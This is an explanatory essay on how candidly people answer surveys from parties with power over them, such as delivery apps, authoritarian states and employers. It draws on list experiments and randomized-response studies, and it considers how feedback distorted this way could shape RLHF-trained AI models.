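# How Honestly People Answer an AI That Has Power Over Them

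## What candor means and how its loss is measured

AI systems increasingly ask people what they want and how they are doing, and some of these systems also decide what work those people get and what it pays. For example, a food delivery app that sets a courier's shifts and pay might ask her, "How satisfied are you with how we assign work?" If she is dissatisfied, she has a reason to hide it, because she needs the app to give her shifts next week. Survey methodologists have spent decades studying how people answer questions from governments and employers. Newer questions are what changes when a machine does the asking, and what an AI model learns when a company trains it on the answers.

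The courier is made up, but delivery companies do everything described in the example. Wolt, a delivery company based in Helsinki, surveys its couriers in the app every week. It reports an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, with 91% satisfied and about 6% giving a 1 or a 2. Wolt (2022) had earlier asked 17,000 couriers a very similar question: "How satisfied are you with your cooperation with Wolt?" As for power, the Italian delivery company Foodinho scored each rider and used the scores to assign delivery slots, usually an hour long, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*. Wolt denies ranking its couriers, so the example combines one company's survey with another company's scoring.

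### Who asks and who decides

A person is candid when what they report matches what they believe or feel, even if the belief is wrong. A courier who mistakenly thinks the app cheats her, and says so, is candid. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a similar distinction from the economist Timur Kuran, between a private preference, which someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference, which that person actually conveys. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. It can fall short of a flat lie, as when a courier who would privately give the app two stars gives it four.

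Power over a respondent is the ability to make the respondent's situation better or worse. *Power and lie detection*, a 2022 psychology paper, gives the common definition as asymmetric control over valued resources, exercised by providing them, withholding them or punishing. Control is asymmetric between Wolt and its couriers. Either side can end the arrangement, but Wolt counts over 150,000 people on its waiting list, while 65% of the couriers in a survey by the research firm Copenhagen Economics said they would have to cut their spending without flexible work. At the extreme, a platform can shut a courier out of their account. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) lists, among the practices behind the fine, the standardised messages that Foodinho sent to couriers when it deactivated or blocked their accounts.

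The party that asks the questions can be different from the party that makes decisions about the people answering. Helming's *Yet to be delivered* announces a survey of riders for Lieferando, a German delivery service whose algorithm decides on shifts, deliveries and even bonuses. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch and a trade union ask the questions, and neither can take away a rider's shifts. Lewis Silkin's *Riders and drivers in the UK gig economy suffer anxiety over ratings* (2025) describes a survey led by the University of Cambridge, which suggests that some two-thirds of food delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers in the UK may work in fear of "unfair feedback". These workers were answering a university, and it is unknown how many would have told the app the same thing.

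Wolt's anonymous channel for reporting concerns is a mixed case. The outside company that runs it has no power over couriers, but the reports are about Wolt, which does. Whether the channel protects candor depends on what a courier believes happens to a report after she sends it.

### Sensitivity bias and its four conditions

To measure lost candor across many people, researchers compare two rates. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, define sensitivity bias as the reported rate of an opinion or behavior minus its true rate, where the gap arises because the question is sensitive. They write it as

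$$\delta = \pi - \pi^*$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who say yes when someone asks them directly and $\pi^*$ is the share for whom yes is true. A positive $\delta$ means overreporting, a negative one underreporting.

Suppose 60% of couriers are satisfied but 80% say they are, a bias of +20 points. If all the satisfied couriers answer truthfully, half of the unhappy 40% must have said they were satisfied. So a bias of only 20 points here means that the company's figures miss half of the unhappy couriers.

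Blair and colleagues argue that the bias occurs for a given respondent if and only if four conditions hold together:

1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning some person or organization whose reaction matters to the answer. (It can also be the respondent's own self-image.)
2. The respondent believes that this referent can infer the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The respondent believes that the referent prefers a particular answer.
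4. The respondent expects that failing to give that answer will cost somebody something: embarrassment, money, or physical harm.

The courier may not have anyone in mind. If she taps a star just to clear the screen before the next order, she isn't considering anyone's reaction. If she stops to think, she might picture a manager at the company, or just "the app". Blair and colleagues wrote their theory about people and organizations, and an algorithm is neither, but the theory still applies if the courier connects the software with a company that can act on what it records. People differ a lot in whom they picture. *Supplementary Materials for When To Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, by Blair, Coppock and Moor, reports that Afrobarometer, a large African opinion survey, ended its interviews by asking respondents who they thought had sent the interviewer. Some said the government, others a university,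 a political party, a private company or God, and the share naming the government varied widely from country to country.

The second condition looks easy to meet because she is logged in under her own account. A promise of anonymity changes this only if she believes it. The word "approximately" matters because, in a town with a dozen couriers, a summary showing two dissatisfied people may identify them almost as well as a list of names would.

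It is usually obvious which answer the app's owner prefers. But Wolt credits courier requests for two features, a map of current demand and early payouts. A courier who has noticed this may conclude that the company welcomes criticism, in which case the third condition fails and she can answer freely. She might also exaggerate her complaints in the hope of getting something fixed. That is also a loss of candor, but in the opposite direction, and the four conditions don't neatly cover it because she is seeking a benefit rather than avoiding harm.

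The fourth condition concerns power. Much of the older literature uses the term "social desirability bias" for the wish to look good. Blair and colleagues find the term too narrow, because people who fear disclosure to a government, an armed group or an employer worry about "not what is socially desirable but instead what is safe". The courier may fear that an unwelcome answer would bring her worse shifts or fewer orders, even without proof that the app works this way. For *Wolt* (2022), Kayser-Bril interviewed three couriers about the company's statement that its dispatch algorithm uses only location and vehicle type. A rider in Berlin sometimes felt that the algorithm "likes me" and sometimes not, and supposed that slow riders get fewer orders. Another was convinced that customer ratings and late deliveries counted. AlgorithmWatch could not verify the company's account. Three interviews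 cannot show how common such beliefs are, but they show that a courier can hold them despite the company's denial.

All four conditions concern what the respondent has in mind, so answers can be biased even if the company never looks at them individually. If a company quietly punishes critics, people will still answer honestly until they find out.

### Other ways for an answer to be wrong

A gap between reports and the truth does not by itself show that anyone was afraid. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Blair and colleagues conclude from ten later experiments that sensitivity, such as shame at not voting, accounts for at most a small part of this kind of error. They consider faulty recall a likelier cause, because people remember voting in some election and assume it was this one. A courier who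 rates last month's assignments by the one terrible Saturday she remembers makes a similar memory error.

People also make random errors, such as misreading a question or hitting the wrong button. On a long scale, these errors tend to cancel out. On a yes-or-no question, they pull the result toward 50%. If 60% of employees are satisfied and one answer in ten is flipped by accident, the company records 58%. Surveying more people would not remove this error, but its direction doesn't depend on what the company wants to hear. If most employees were unhappy, it would raise reported satisfaction.

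The definition of sensitivity bias assumes that each respondent has a true value to hide, but some people have no opinion, such as a courier who has never wondered how the app assigns work. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this problem to the human judgments that developers use to train AI. They draw on survey research in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers. They propose detecting answers that don't reflect an opinion by asking the question again later, or in different words, and checking whether the answer changes.

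That test is poor at detecting fear. A courier who gives five stars every week because she thinks it prudent will answer the same way however the question is worded, and would pass for someone with a settled opinion. Her behavior could expose her. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect genuine preferences to predict what people choose, and a workforce that reports great satisfaction while gradually leaving for a competitor fails that second test.

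Finally, some people do not answer. Deliveroo's *Annual Report 2022* reports global rider satisfaction of 83%, based on a survey that about 22% of riders completed. Even if all of those riders were candid, the figure does not show what the rest think or why they did not respond.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers need the true rate to calculate sensitivity bias, but people hide the answers that would reveal it. Researchers can check answers to a few questions against records, but no such records exist for opinions. They instead use methods that let people answer without revealing their individual views. The list experiment is the best known of these among political scientists.

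A random half of the couriers see four harmless statements: "I deliver by bicycle", "I worked last Sunday", "I have a second job" and "I have lived in this city for more than a year". They report how many are true of them, but not which. The other half do the same with a fifth statement added, "I am satisfied with how the app assigns work". Because the couriers were split at random, the two groups should on average match on the harmless statements. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.7, the extra 0.6 comes from the fifth statement, and an estimated 60% of couriers are satisfied. If 80% say yes when the company asks them directly, the sensitivity bias is +20 points.

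A bias of 20 points would be large compared with those found in past studies. Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions across 30 years of studies and found that the gap between the two is typically under 10 points. The gap is close to zero on some topics but averages about 14 points when people are asked whether they support an authoritarian government.

Blair and colleagues also analyze a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. The harmless items included seeing campaign posters and reading the newspaper. One group's list added an item about receiving money from a party or politician, and another's added one about voting for somebody because of the money. In the published data, respondents counted an average of 1.73 items on the plain list, 1.93 with the first extra item and 1.96 with the second. The differences imply that about 20% received money and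 about 23% let it sway their vote. The second share can hardly exceed the first in reality, which gives an idea of how imprecise these estimates are. When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted to taking money as the list suggested, but clearly fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote, so people were guarded only about the influence.

Besides the random split, the method assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others and that people count it truthfully. The second assumption is doubtful when a truthful count would be the lowest or highest possible. A dissatisfied courier to whom none of the harmless statements applies would have to report zero, which would reveal her dissatisfaction, so careful designers include a harmless statement that is true of nearly everybody. A list also can't help with people who hide the answer from themselves.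 The protection it offers makes the results roughly 14 times noisier than those from a direct question to the same number of people.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Are people less honest with an AI that has power over them?" leaves out the thing to compare with. There are at least three candidates, and they can give different answers about the same people. Suppose that 60% of couriers are truly satisfied, and that four askers would get these rates of "yes" (the figures are invented):

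| Asker | With power over the courier | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 80% | 65% |
| Human | 85% | 68% |

The measured loss of candor depends on the comparison. Couriers report 80% satisfaction to an AI that has power over them and 85% to a human who has the same power. The AI's figure is closer to the truth, so a company could honestly announce that its couriers are more candid with the app than with their old dispatcher. But the AI's figure is also 15 points higher than it would be if the AI had no power. It is only 12 points higher than the figure a neutral human interviewer gets, because that comparison combines the 15 points that power adds with the 3 that a machine takes away.

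To isolate how power affects people's answers to an AI, an experiment has to compare an AI that has power over them with one that doesn't. Most experiments instead compare an AI with a human who has the same power over the respondent. That comparison is useful to an employer choosing between a human interviewer and an automated one. But a finding that people are more candid with the AI doesn't show how much its power changes their answers.

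### From an answer to a trained model

Companies use answers like the courier's for more than satisfaction reports. Suppose the delivery company wants a model that draws up rosters. It could show couriers two rosters at a time and ask which is better. A collection of such judgments is preference data. Typically each entry holds a prompt, the response that the person preferred and the response that the person rejected. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every response a single score $r$, and in the most common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

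$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. In the last step, the developer trains the main model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of ChatGPT's early success and says it is now one part of a longer process in which models also train on tasks with checkable answers. Some preference labels come from other AI systems or automatic checks instead of people.

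According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a reward model's score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator actually uses. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that preference data are not ground truth, because people judge under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure. Fear of the asker is not on that list, but it would affect the data in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the procedure assumes that people have preferences about the responses, that the task captures them, and that combining many answers recovers the signal. They mostly doubt that the preferences exist. The courier has a preference and knows what it is, but the question fails to capture it.

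The worry about powerful AI and candor can now take the form of an argument:

1. When people believe that a party with power over them can trace their answers, some of them shade those answers toward what they think that party prefers.
2. Putting a machine in the place of a human asker removes some of the embarrassment of an unwelcome answer but leaves its consequences in place.
3. Some of the human feedback that developers use to train AI comes from people in this position.
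4. Training on that feedback does not average the distortion out.
5. Therefore some AI systems learn, in part, what people consider it safe to say instead of what they want.

Each step can fail separately, with different results. If people forget the consequences once no human is watching, they answer an AI with power about as candidly as any other AI, and the rest of the argument doesn't apply. If developers collect feedback only from people who have nothing to fear from them, the courier's caution distorts the company's satisfaction figures but doesn't affect the developers' feedback. Whether averaging helps depends on the direction of the errors. They would roughly cancel if as many couriers exaggerated their complaints as hid them, but if nearly all of them lean toward "satisfied", surveying another ten thousand makes the company's estimate more precise while leaving it too high.

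## How people answer when the state may be listening

The argument's first premise is that people shade their answers toward what a powerful party prefers when they believe that party can trace them. Authoritarian states are a good place to test this because a government that jails its critics has more power over people than any delivery app does, and researchers have surveyed citizens of these states for decades. If people there answered honestly, it would be hard to believe that couriers lie about their shifts.

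### The average gap under authoritarian rule

People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14.2 points across 21 studies in the list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The researchers were surprised to find almost no bias in answers about prejudice over race, religion and sexual orientation.

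The bias varies widely around the 14.2-point average. Blair and colleagues estimate that the true bias lies between 4.5 and 23.9 points in the middle half of cases, and between −14 and +42 points in 95% of cases. There may therefore be authoritarian countries where people don't overstate anything.

People also seem to hide opposition. In 13 studies where researchers expected this, the share of people who admitted to critical views when asked directly was, on average, about 8 percentage points lower than the share estimated from list experiments. The 95% interval for that average just reaches zero.

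These figures equal the true bias only if people counted the items on the lists honestly and carefully.

### Surveys in China

When asked directly in surveys, around 90% of people in China routinely say they trust or support the central government. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used a web survey to ask four common questions about regime support, both directly and as list experiments. Support was 16 to 22 percentage points higher on all four when people were asked directly. Wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents censored themselves most.

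Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online in spring 2018 for *Making the List* (2022). One group saw a list of neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police, and reported how many of the four they trusted. A second group saw the same list plus the central government, and a third saw it plus their local government. Another pair of lists dealt with the presidential term limit, which China had abolished that March.

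| Question | Asked directly | By list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
| Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 points |
| Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 points |

The last row leaves out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. The local figure is too imprecise to rely on. Blair and colleagues calculate that even a survey of 2,000 people would often miss a bias of 10 points, let alone one of 5.

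The gap is widest on the term limit, where a "no" meant opposing something the leadership had just done, as we would expect if people were afraid. Fear explains the other two rows less well, because local governments carry out most of the repression in China, yet people exaggerated their trust in the central government more. Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, the degree to which someone adjusts their behavior to make a good impression, and found that high self-monitors overstated trust in the central government more than low self-monitors did. So some of that gap is probably deference or good manners. Self-monitoring made no significant difference on the term limit, where they suggest that fear was the main motive.

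Two more online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, found larger gaps between direct answers and list estimates. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, while the lists implied 65 to 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 86% in direct answers and just over half in the list estimates. Among people who said they would not join a protest, 8% gave fear of the consequences as their reason when asked directly. The lists implied that fear held back nearly 40% of respondents.

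By contrast, a face-to-face survey from 2012–13 found a gap of just 4 points. Nicholson and Huang describe it as the only list experiment on political trust in China with a nationally representative sample. People may have grown more cautious since then, or people who take online surveys may differ from everyone else.

Online respondents may also count carelessly, and that can look like fear. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, which reads as 50% support regardless of what the person thinks. If true support is 90%, careless counting therefore drags the list estimate down toward 50% and opens a gap with the direct question. (In the 2020 surveys, the results barely changed when the researchers dropped inattentive respondents.)

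### Artificial deflation in Russia

The best-known case of a small gap between direct answers and list experiments is in Russia. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real*, ran list experiments in early 2015, when 86 to 88% of Russians told pollsters directly that they supported Vladimir Putin. The list experiments put his support at about 80%, and the researchers concluded that most of his support was genuine.

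Even the small gap may have had nothing to do with fear. People may undercount items on longer lists, a problem called artificial deflation. Only the longer list includes the sensitive item, so undercounting makes that item look less popular than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran the same kind of experiment with Fidel Castro in Putin's place as a placebo. Russians have little reason to lie about Castro, yet 60% said they supported him when asked directly, while the list experiment put his support at only 51%, about the same gap as for Putin.

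PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real*, a memo by the same researchers, describes a second placebo that used a list of personal characteristics, with "over 55" as the added item. The list and the direct question both gave about 28%. The memo also considers the opposite error, in which the list overstates Putin's support. A frightened person who supported none of the four politicians might have answered "one" to avoid a revealing zero. About a third of respondents answered "one". If all of them were lying, Putin's real support was only around 45%. The researchers thought this implausible, because it would mean that nobody supported only Putin.

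Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022, as repression increased. This time the gaps were large for Putin, and they were large for Castro too:

| Politician | Date | Asked directly | By list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March 2015 | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 points |
| Castro | March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
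| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 points |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 points |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 points |

Comparing Putin's gap with Castro's removes most of the evidence that about 20% of Russians were pretending to support Putin. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982, also had a gap of 22 points. In June 2022 the researchers tried lists of ordinary statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", in case the lists of politicians had caused the gaps. The gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

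Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. They also asked about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny shortly after his arrest in 2021. He had 20 to 22% support when they asked directly and 15 to 23% in list experiments. If fear explained the Putin gap, Russians would have to have been afraid to disown Castro and Brezhnev but comfortable admitting that they supported a man the state had just jailed. The same data may also point to some hidden opposition, because if the lists deflated Navalny's support the way they seem to have deflated everyone else's, more people supported him than would say so.

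Deflation casts doubt on the 14.2-point average as well, and on the Chinese gaps, because it makes hidden doubts about a government look more common than they are. But it can't explain why people admit to opposition less often directly than by list, since it would push that gap the other way. The two averages from Blair and colleagues allow a rough correction. Suppose that people shade both kinds of answer by $b$ points, upward for support and downward for opposition, and that deflation lowers every list estimate by $d$ points. Then

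$$b + d = 14.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b - d = 8$$

which gives $b \approx 11$ and $d \approx 3$. The assumptions are crude (gaps in the Russian placebos with politicians ranged from 9 to 31 points), but they show that a sizable bias can survive a moderate amount of deflation. The Chinese result about protest survives for the same reason. Deflation would have made fear look rarer by list, and there it looked far more common. Careless counting could still account for part of both results, since it pulls rare answers up toward 50%.

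### Who people think is asking

Researchers can also look for fear by comparing people who think the government is asking with people who think it isn't. *The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg 2017) did this with Afrobarometer's closing question, which asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Interviewers introduce themselves as independent, but over five rounds of the survey 53% of respondents said the government had sent the interviewer, 32% named someone independent and 15% didn't know.

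In Guinea in 2013, 56% of respondents who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of those who didn't think so. In Ghana, a much more democratic country, the difference was 4 points.

Tannenberg then analyzed more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries, adjusting for age, gender, education, poverty and other traits. In the more autocratic countries, people who suspected the government was behind the survey reported more trust in the president and the ruling party, less trust in the opposition, and less corruption in the president's office. The gap in trust in the president shrank as countries became more democratic, and was no longer statistically significant above about 0.8 on an index of democracy that runs from 0 to 1.

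Fear seems to explain the gap better than a trusting nature or politeness toward officials. If the people who suspected the government was behind the survey were just more trusting, they should also have trusted their neighbors and relatives more. Tannenberg found no such difference in the round with the most data on those questions, which covered 42,000 people. If people were just being polite to anyone they took for an official, the gap should also appear in democracies, where the suspicion is about as common, but it doesn't. In 2012, 46 to 47% of respondents had this suspicion in both Cape Verde and Sudan, the most and least democratic countries in the sample, but the two governments differed in what they might do to someone who gave the wrong answer.

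Evidence from Kenya supports this reading, because the danger there changed within a few years. In 2003 and 2005, Tannenberg found no significant gap between Kenyans who suspected the government was behind the survey and those who didn't. After the political violence of 2007–08, which killed some 1,300 people, those who suspected the government were 12 percentage points more likely to say they trusted the president a lot.

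Some results don't fit the explanation that fear drives the gap. In Sudan, people who suspected the government was behind the survey reported *less* trust in President al-Bashir. In an earlier round with fewer countries, the gap also appeared in reported trust in neighbors and relatives, where fear shouldn't matter.

A more basic problem is that people were grouped by who they thought had sent the interviewer, not assigned at random. Someone who votes for the ruling party and hears mostly state radio may trust the president and also assume that the government runs every survey. If state media dominate more in autocracies, that could produce a gap there and none in Ghana, even if nobody was afraid. The gap could also understate how much people held back overall, because those who believed the survey was independent may still have worried that the authorities would see their answers.

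### When the state really is asking

*'Fear of the State' in governance surveys* (Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2019) examines the selection problem in eight African countries, using 21 questions about democracy, trust and corruption.

They first repeated the comparison by suspected sponsor. With all eight countries combined, people who thought the government was asking did report more trust in every institution and less corruption at every level. But these people were also different. They were about 13 points more likely to live in rural areas, 7 points more likely to be women, and less educated. In Burundi, they were 15 points more likely to support the ruling party. (That last difference is hard to interpret, because a frightened person might also claim to support the ruling party.)

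Calvo and colleagues then matched each person who suspected the government with a similar person who didn't. Most gaps within single countries stopped being statistically significant. In Burundi, where nearly all the trust and corruption questions had shown a gap, only two of the 21 questions still did. So selection probably explains part of Tannenberg's result, but it may not explain all of it, because a modest difference can easily go undetected in a sample of 1,200 people. With all countries combined, satisfaction with democracy still differed by 0.22 points on a four-point scale after matching.

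They also reanalyzed trust in neighbors in the same round where Tannenberg had found no difference, but kept all four answer options instead of collapsing them into two. People who suspected the government tended to report more trust in their neighbors, clearly so in Burundi and several other countries. This considerably weakens the case for fear as the explanation, because the apolitical questions were supposed to show no such difference.

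Calvo and colleagues' last test compared Afrobarometer's interviews with surveys by national statistics offices, which are part of the state. This test doesn't depend on what respondents believed. The offices had asked 98,530 people similar questions in the same eight countries where Afrobarometer interviewed 11,981. The surveys took place within about a year of each other, and both used random samples of the population. If people soften their answers for the state, the statistics offices should have received more positive ones. They found no systematic difference of this kind. People also skipped under 1% of the statistics offices' questions, compared with 3.5% of Afrobarometer's.

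This is serious evidence against the premise, but the comparison is less sensitive to fear than it looks. Afrobarometer is independent, yet 47% of its respondents in these countries thought the government had sent it. Suppose that fear adds 10 points to reported trust among people who think the government sent the interviewer, and that everyone in the official survey thinks so. The two surveys would then differ by only about 5 points, because fear would also raise reported trust among nearly half of Afrobarometer's respondents.

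Which part of the state is asking also matters. Statistics offices mostly ask about jobs and living conditions, and people may not expect a bad answer to reach the police. These surveys also had specially trained interviewers and independent steering committees, and Calvo and colleagues limit their conclusion to surveys with similar safeguards. If people answered freely for these reasons, then state power distorts answers only when people have some reason to think it will be used on them.

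### Reminding people of surveillance

Random assignment avoids the selection problem. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) recruited 5,025 people in Kazakhstan for an online survey in November 2023, less than two years after the government violently put down mass protests. Some read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. Others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read only standard instructions.

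Everyone was then asked whether four things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. They could also choose "prefer not to answer". On the three political questions, the reminder raised the share who chose this by an average of 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on the question about working hours, so it didn't simply make people less cooperative. Most of the effect came from the protest question, where refusals rose from 28.6% to 32.6%. The effect was weak for the invasion question and not significant for the sanctions question.

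An increase of 3.3 points is small, but the experiment measures only what a reminder of surveillance adds. More than a quarter of the control group declined to answer the protest question without one, and some of them may already have been thinking about surveillance. Promising encryption didn't lower the share who declined. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, and that the encryption message may have been too similar to the control text. Some people may also not have believed the message.

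The reminder mostly affected people who follow foreign media. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, and everyone else's by 0.9. These people are normally more willing to answer political questions, so they may know better which answers are risky. Or the others may already have been refusing so often that there was little room for an increase.

Refusing to answer can distort a survey's result less than lying. Among those who answered the protest question, about 45% of the control group said that protest was justified, compared with 44% of those who had read the reminder. People on both sides had refused to answer, so the balance of opinion hardly changed. The experiment can't show whether some of those who answered also changed what they said.

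People in democracies also react to reminders of state surveillance. *Evade and Deceive* (Eck, Hatz and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar online experiment in Japan, where people were substantially more likely to quit the survey after a reminder that the government could monitor them, even though quitting meant forfeiting their payment. In Kazakhstan, seven people left after reading the surveillance message, the same number as in the control group. Tannenberg's comparison covers only people who stayed to the last question, so it would miss the reaction seen in Japan.

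### When power brings benefits

A state can also give people jobs, permits and aid. Which way people shade their answers then depends on what they think will earn them those benefits.

When the state rewards loyalty, people's answers look much like those given out of fear. Tannenberg points out that in semi-democratic countries that run on patronage, people may worry less about violence than about losing favors. The Chinese surveys are consistent with this. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in both levels of government, while people with low incomes did not. Nicholson and Huang had expected this because they reasoned that people who have done well under the system have more to lose.

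When people believe that help goes to those who need it most, they have a reason to sound worse off than they are. Suppose an official asks villagers how many meals they missed last month, and the villagers believe their answers will decide who gets grain. A family that missed two meals has a reason to say ten. If the official then asks what they think of the grain program, the same family has a reason to praise it. The survey would overstate both how hungry the village is and how happy it is with the government. A company could get similarly exaggerated answers if it asked couriers how satisfied they are and how badly they need extra shifts.

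People may also shade their answers when they think the asker is independent of the government. Tannenberg raises the possibility, without testing it, that some respondents associate an independent research organization with development aid and exaggerate their hardship to attract more of it. If so, the people who believed Afrobarometer was independent could be the less candid group on questions about food or income. A difference between the two groups therefore doesn't show which one is shading its answers.

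Shame can discourage people from exaggerating their need. Blair and colleagues found that direct questions understate vote buying by 8.4 points on average across 19 studies, after correction. One reason to deny selling a vote is that it's illegal in most places, but researchers have also suggested that people don't want to seem poor enough to do it. Someone applying for aid may feel the same embarrassment, but has to weigh it against the money.

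## How employees answer when the employer asks

An employer can punish critics by cutting their hours, passing them over for promotion or dismissing them, though it can't jail them. Most AI systems with power over the people they question operate in workplaces, so evidence from employees is more relevant to the argument than evidence from citizens of authoritarian states. Researchers who work with a company can also vary how easily an answer can be traced to the employee who gave it, while keeping everything else the same.

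### Voice and three kinds of silence

People who study organizations use "voice" for telling those in charge about problems or ideas, and "silence" for deliberately withholding them. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) divides silence by motive. Suppose a courier notices that the app keeps sending riders down a dangerous road, but says nothing. Her silence is defensive if she fears for her shifts, acquiescent if she has given up because the company ignored her last three complaints, and prosocial if she wants to keep a dispatcher she likes out of trouble.

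Anonymity directly addresses only defensive silence. Nobody can punish the courier for a complaint that can't be traced to her. But an anonymous complaint is no more likely than a signed one to get the route changed, and it causes the dispatcher just as much trouble.

Fear may not be the most common reason employees stay silent. Kirrane, O'Shea and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the role of discrete emotions in silence versus speaking up*, asked 110 employees on management courses at an Irish university to recall a recent time they chose to stay silent at work and write down why. Of the 328 reasons that clearly fitted one of three kinds, 42% were acquiescent (speaking up seemed pointless), 32.4% were prosocial (silence protected other people or the organisation) and 25.6% were defensive (speaking up seemed risky). Anonymity would have dealt with the defensive reasons, about a quarter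 of the total. However, about two-thirds of the participants were managers, and employees with less secure jobs probably have more to fear.

*Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of only −0.15 between voice (speaking up) and silence (holding back), so some people speak up often and still hold a lot back. Silence was more closely tied to psychological safety, the sense that speaking up is not risky, while voice was more closely tied to people's belief that they could have an impact. If a company guarantees anonymity and then ignores the results, employees may be less afraid to speak up but still feel that it is futile.

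Resignation can distort a survey too. Van Dyne and colleagues describe acquiescent voice, in which people go along because disagreeing seems pointless. A courier who gives the app four stars for that reason inflates its score as much as a frightened courier does. But her answer isn't sensitivity bias as Blair and colleagues define it, because she doesn't expect an honest answer to harm anyone.

### Hard garbling in two garment factories

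*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fear of being traced keeps workers from reporting harassment. The study was done with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that had more than 25,000 workers and whose senior managers wanted to learn how supervisors treated them. Interviewers from an independent research institute phoned 2,245 workers from two plants outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About 80% of the workers were women, and more than 90% of the managers were men. The workers knew that senior management would see the overall results.

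The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to hard garbling. Under hard garbling, the system records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a fixed share of "no" answers, in this case 20%, to "yes". Interviewers explained this to the workers before asking the questions. If a supervisor saw the records, a worker could claim that the system had changed their answer to "yes".

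In a list experiment, a frightened respondent can undo the protection by always reporting a low number. Hard garbling prevents this, because about a fifth of the records will show a "yes" even if everyone in the plant says "no".

The researchers can still work out how many people said "yes". If $y$ is the share of records that show a "yes" and $g$ is the share of "no" answers that the system changes, the share of workers who actually said "yes" is

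$$r = \frac{y - g}{1 - g}$$

Suppose 57 of 1,000 workers say they were physically harassed. The system changes a fifth of the other 943 answers, about 189, to yes, so the records show 246 complaints. The formula gives $(0.246 - 0.2)/0.8 \approx 0.057$, or 5.7%, the rate the researchers estimated for physical harassment.

The result is noisier than a direct count because chance affects how many answers the system changes. To limit this, the researchers chose two of every ten interviews in advance and recorded a "yes" in those whatever the worker said. According to their formulas, changing each "no" independently would add a typical error of about 1.5 points to the estimate in this example. Fixing the number of interviews reduces that error to about 0.4 points.

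A supervisor can learn much less from an individual record than from the total. Only 57 of the 246 recorded complaints are real, so if he sees a "yes" next to a worker's name, there is about a 23% chance that she complained. If she had answered "yes" to a direct question, he could be certain.

Boudreau and colleagues also model a harassed worker's decision. Let $P$ be the satisfaction she gets from speaking up, $S$ the good she expects a recorded complaint to do, $p$ the chance that the record leaks, and $K$ the cost of retaliation if it does. Saying "yes" is worth $P + S - pK$ to her. Saying "no" is worth $g(S - pK)$, because the system may turn her answer into a complaint anyway. She therefore says "yes" when

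$$P + (1 - g)(S - pK) \geq 0$$

Garbling lowers $K$, because the supervisor has less reason to retaliate when he can't be sure that she complained. It also makes "no" a less safe answer, because someone who never complained can end up with a complaint next to her name. The researchers found no sign that this harmed workers. When they called back two weeks later, mental health and job satisfaction were slightly better in the garbled group, though not significantly so.

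Hard garbling raised reports of all three kinds of harassment:

| Harassment by the supervisor | Asked directly (control group) | Added by garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

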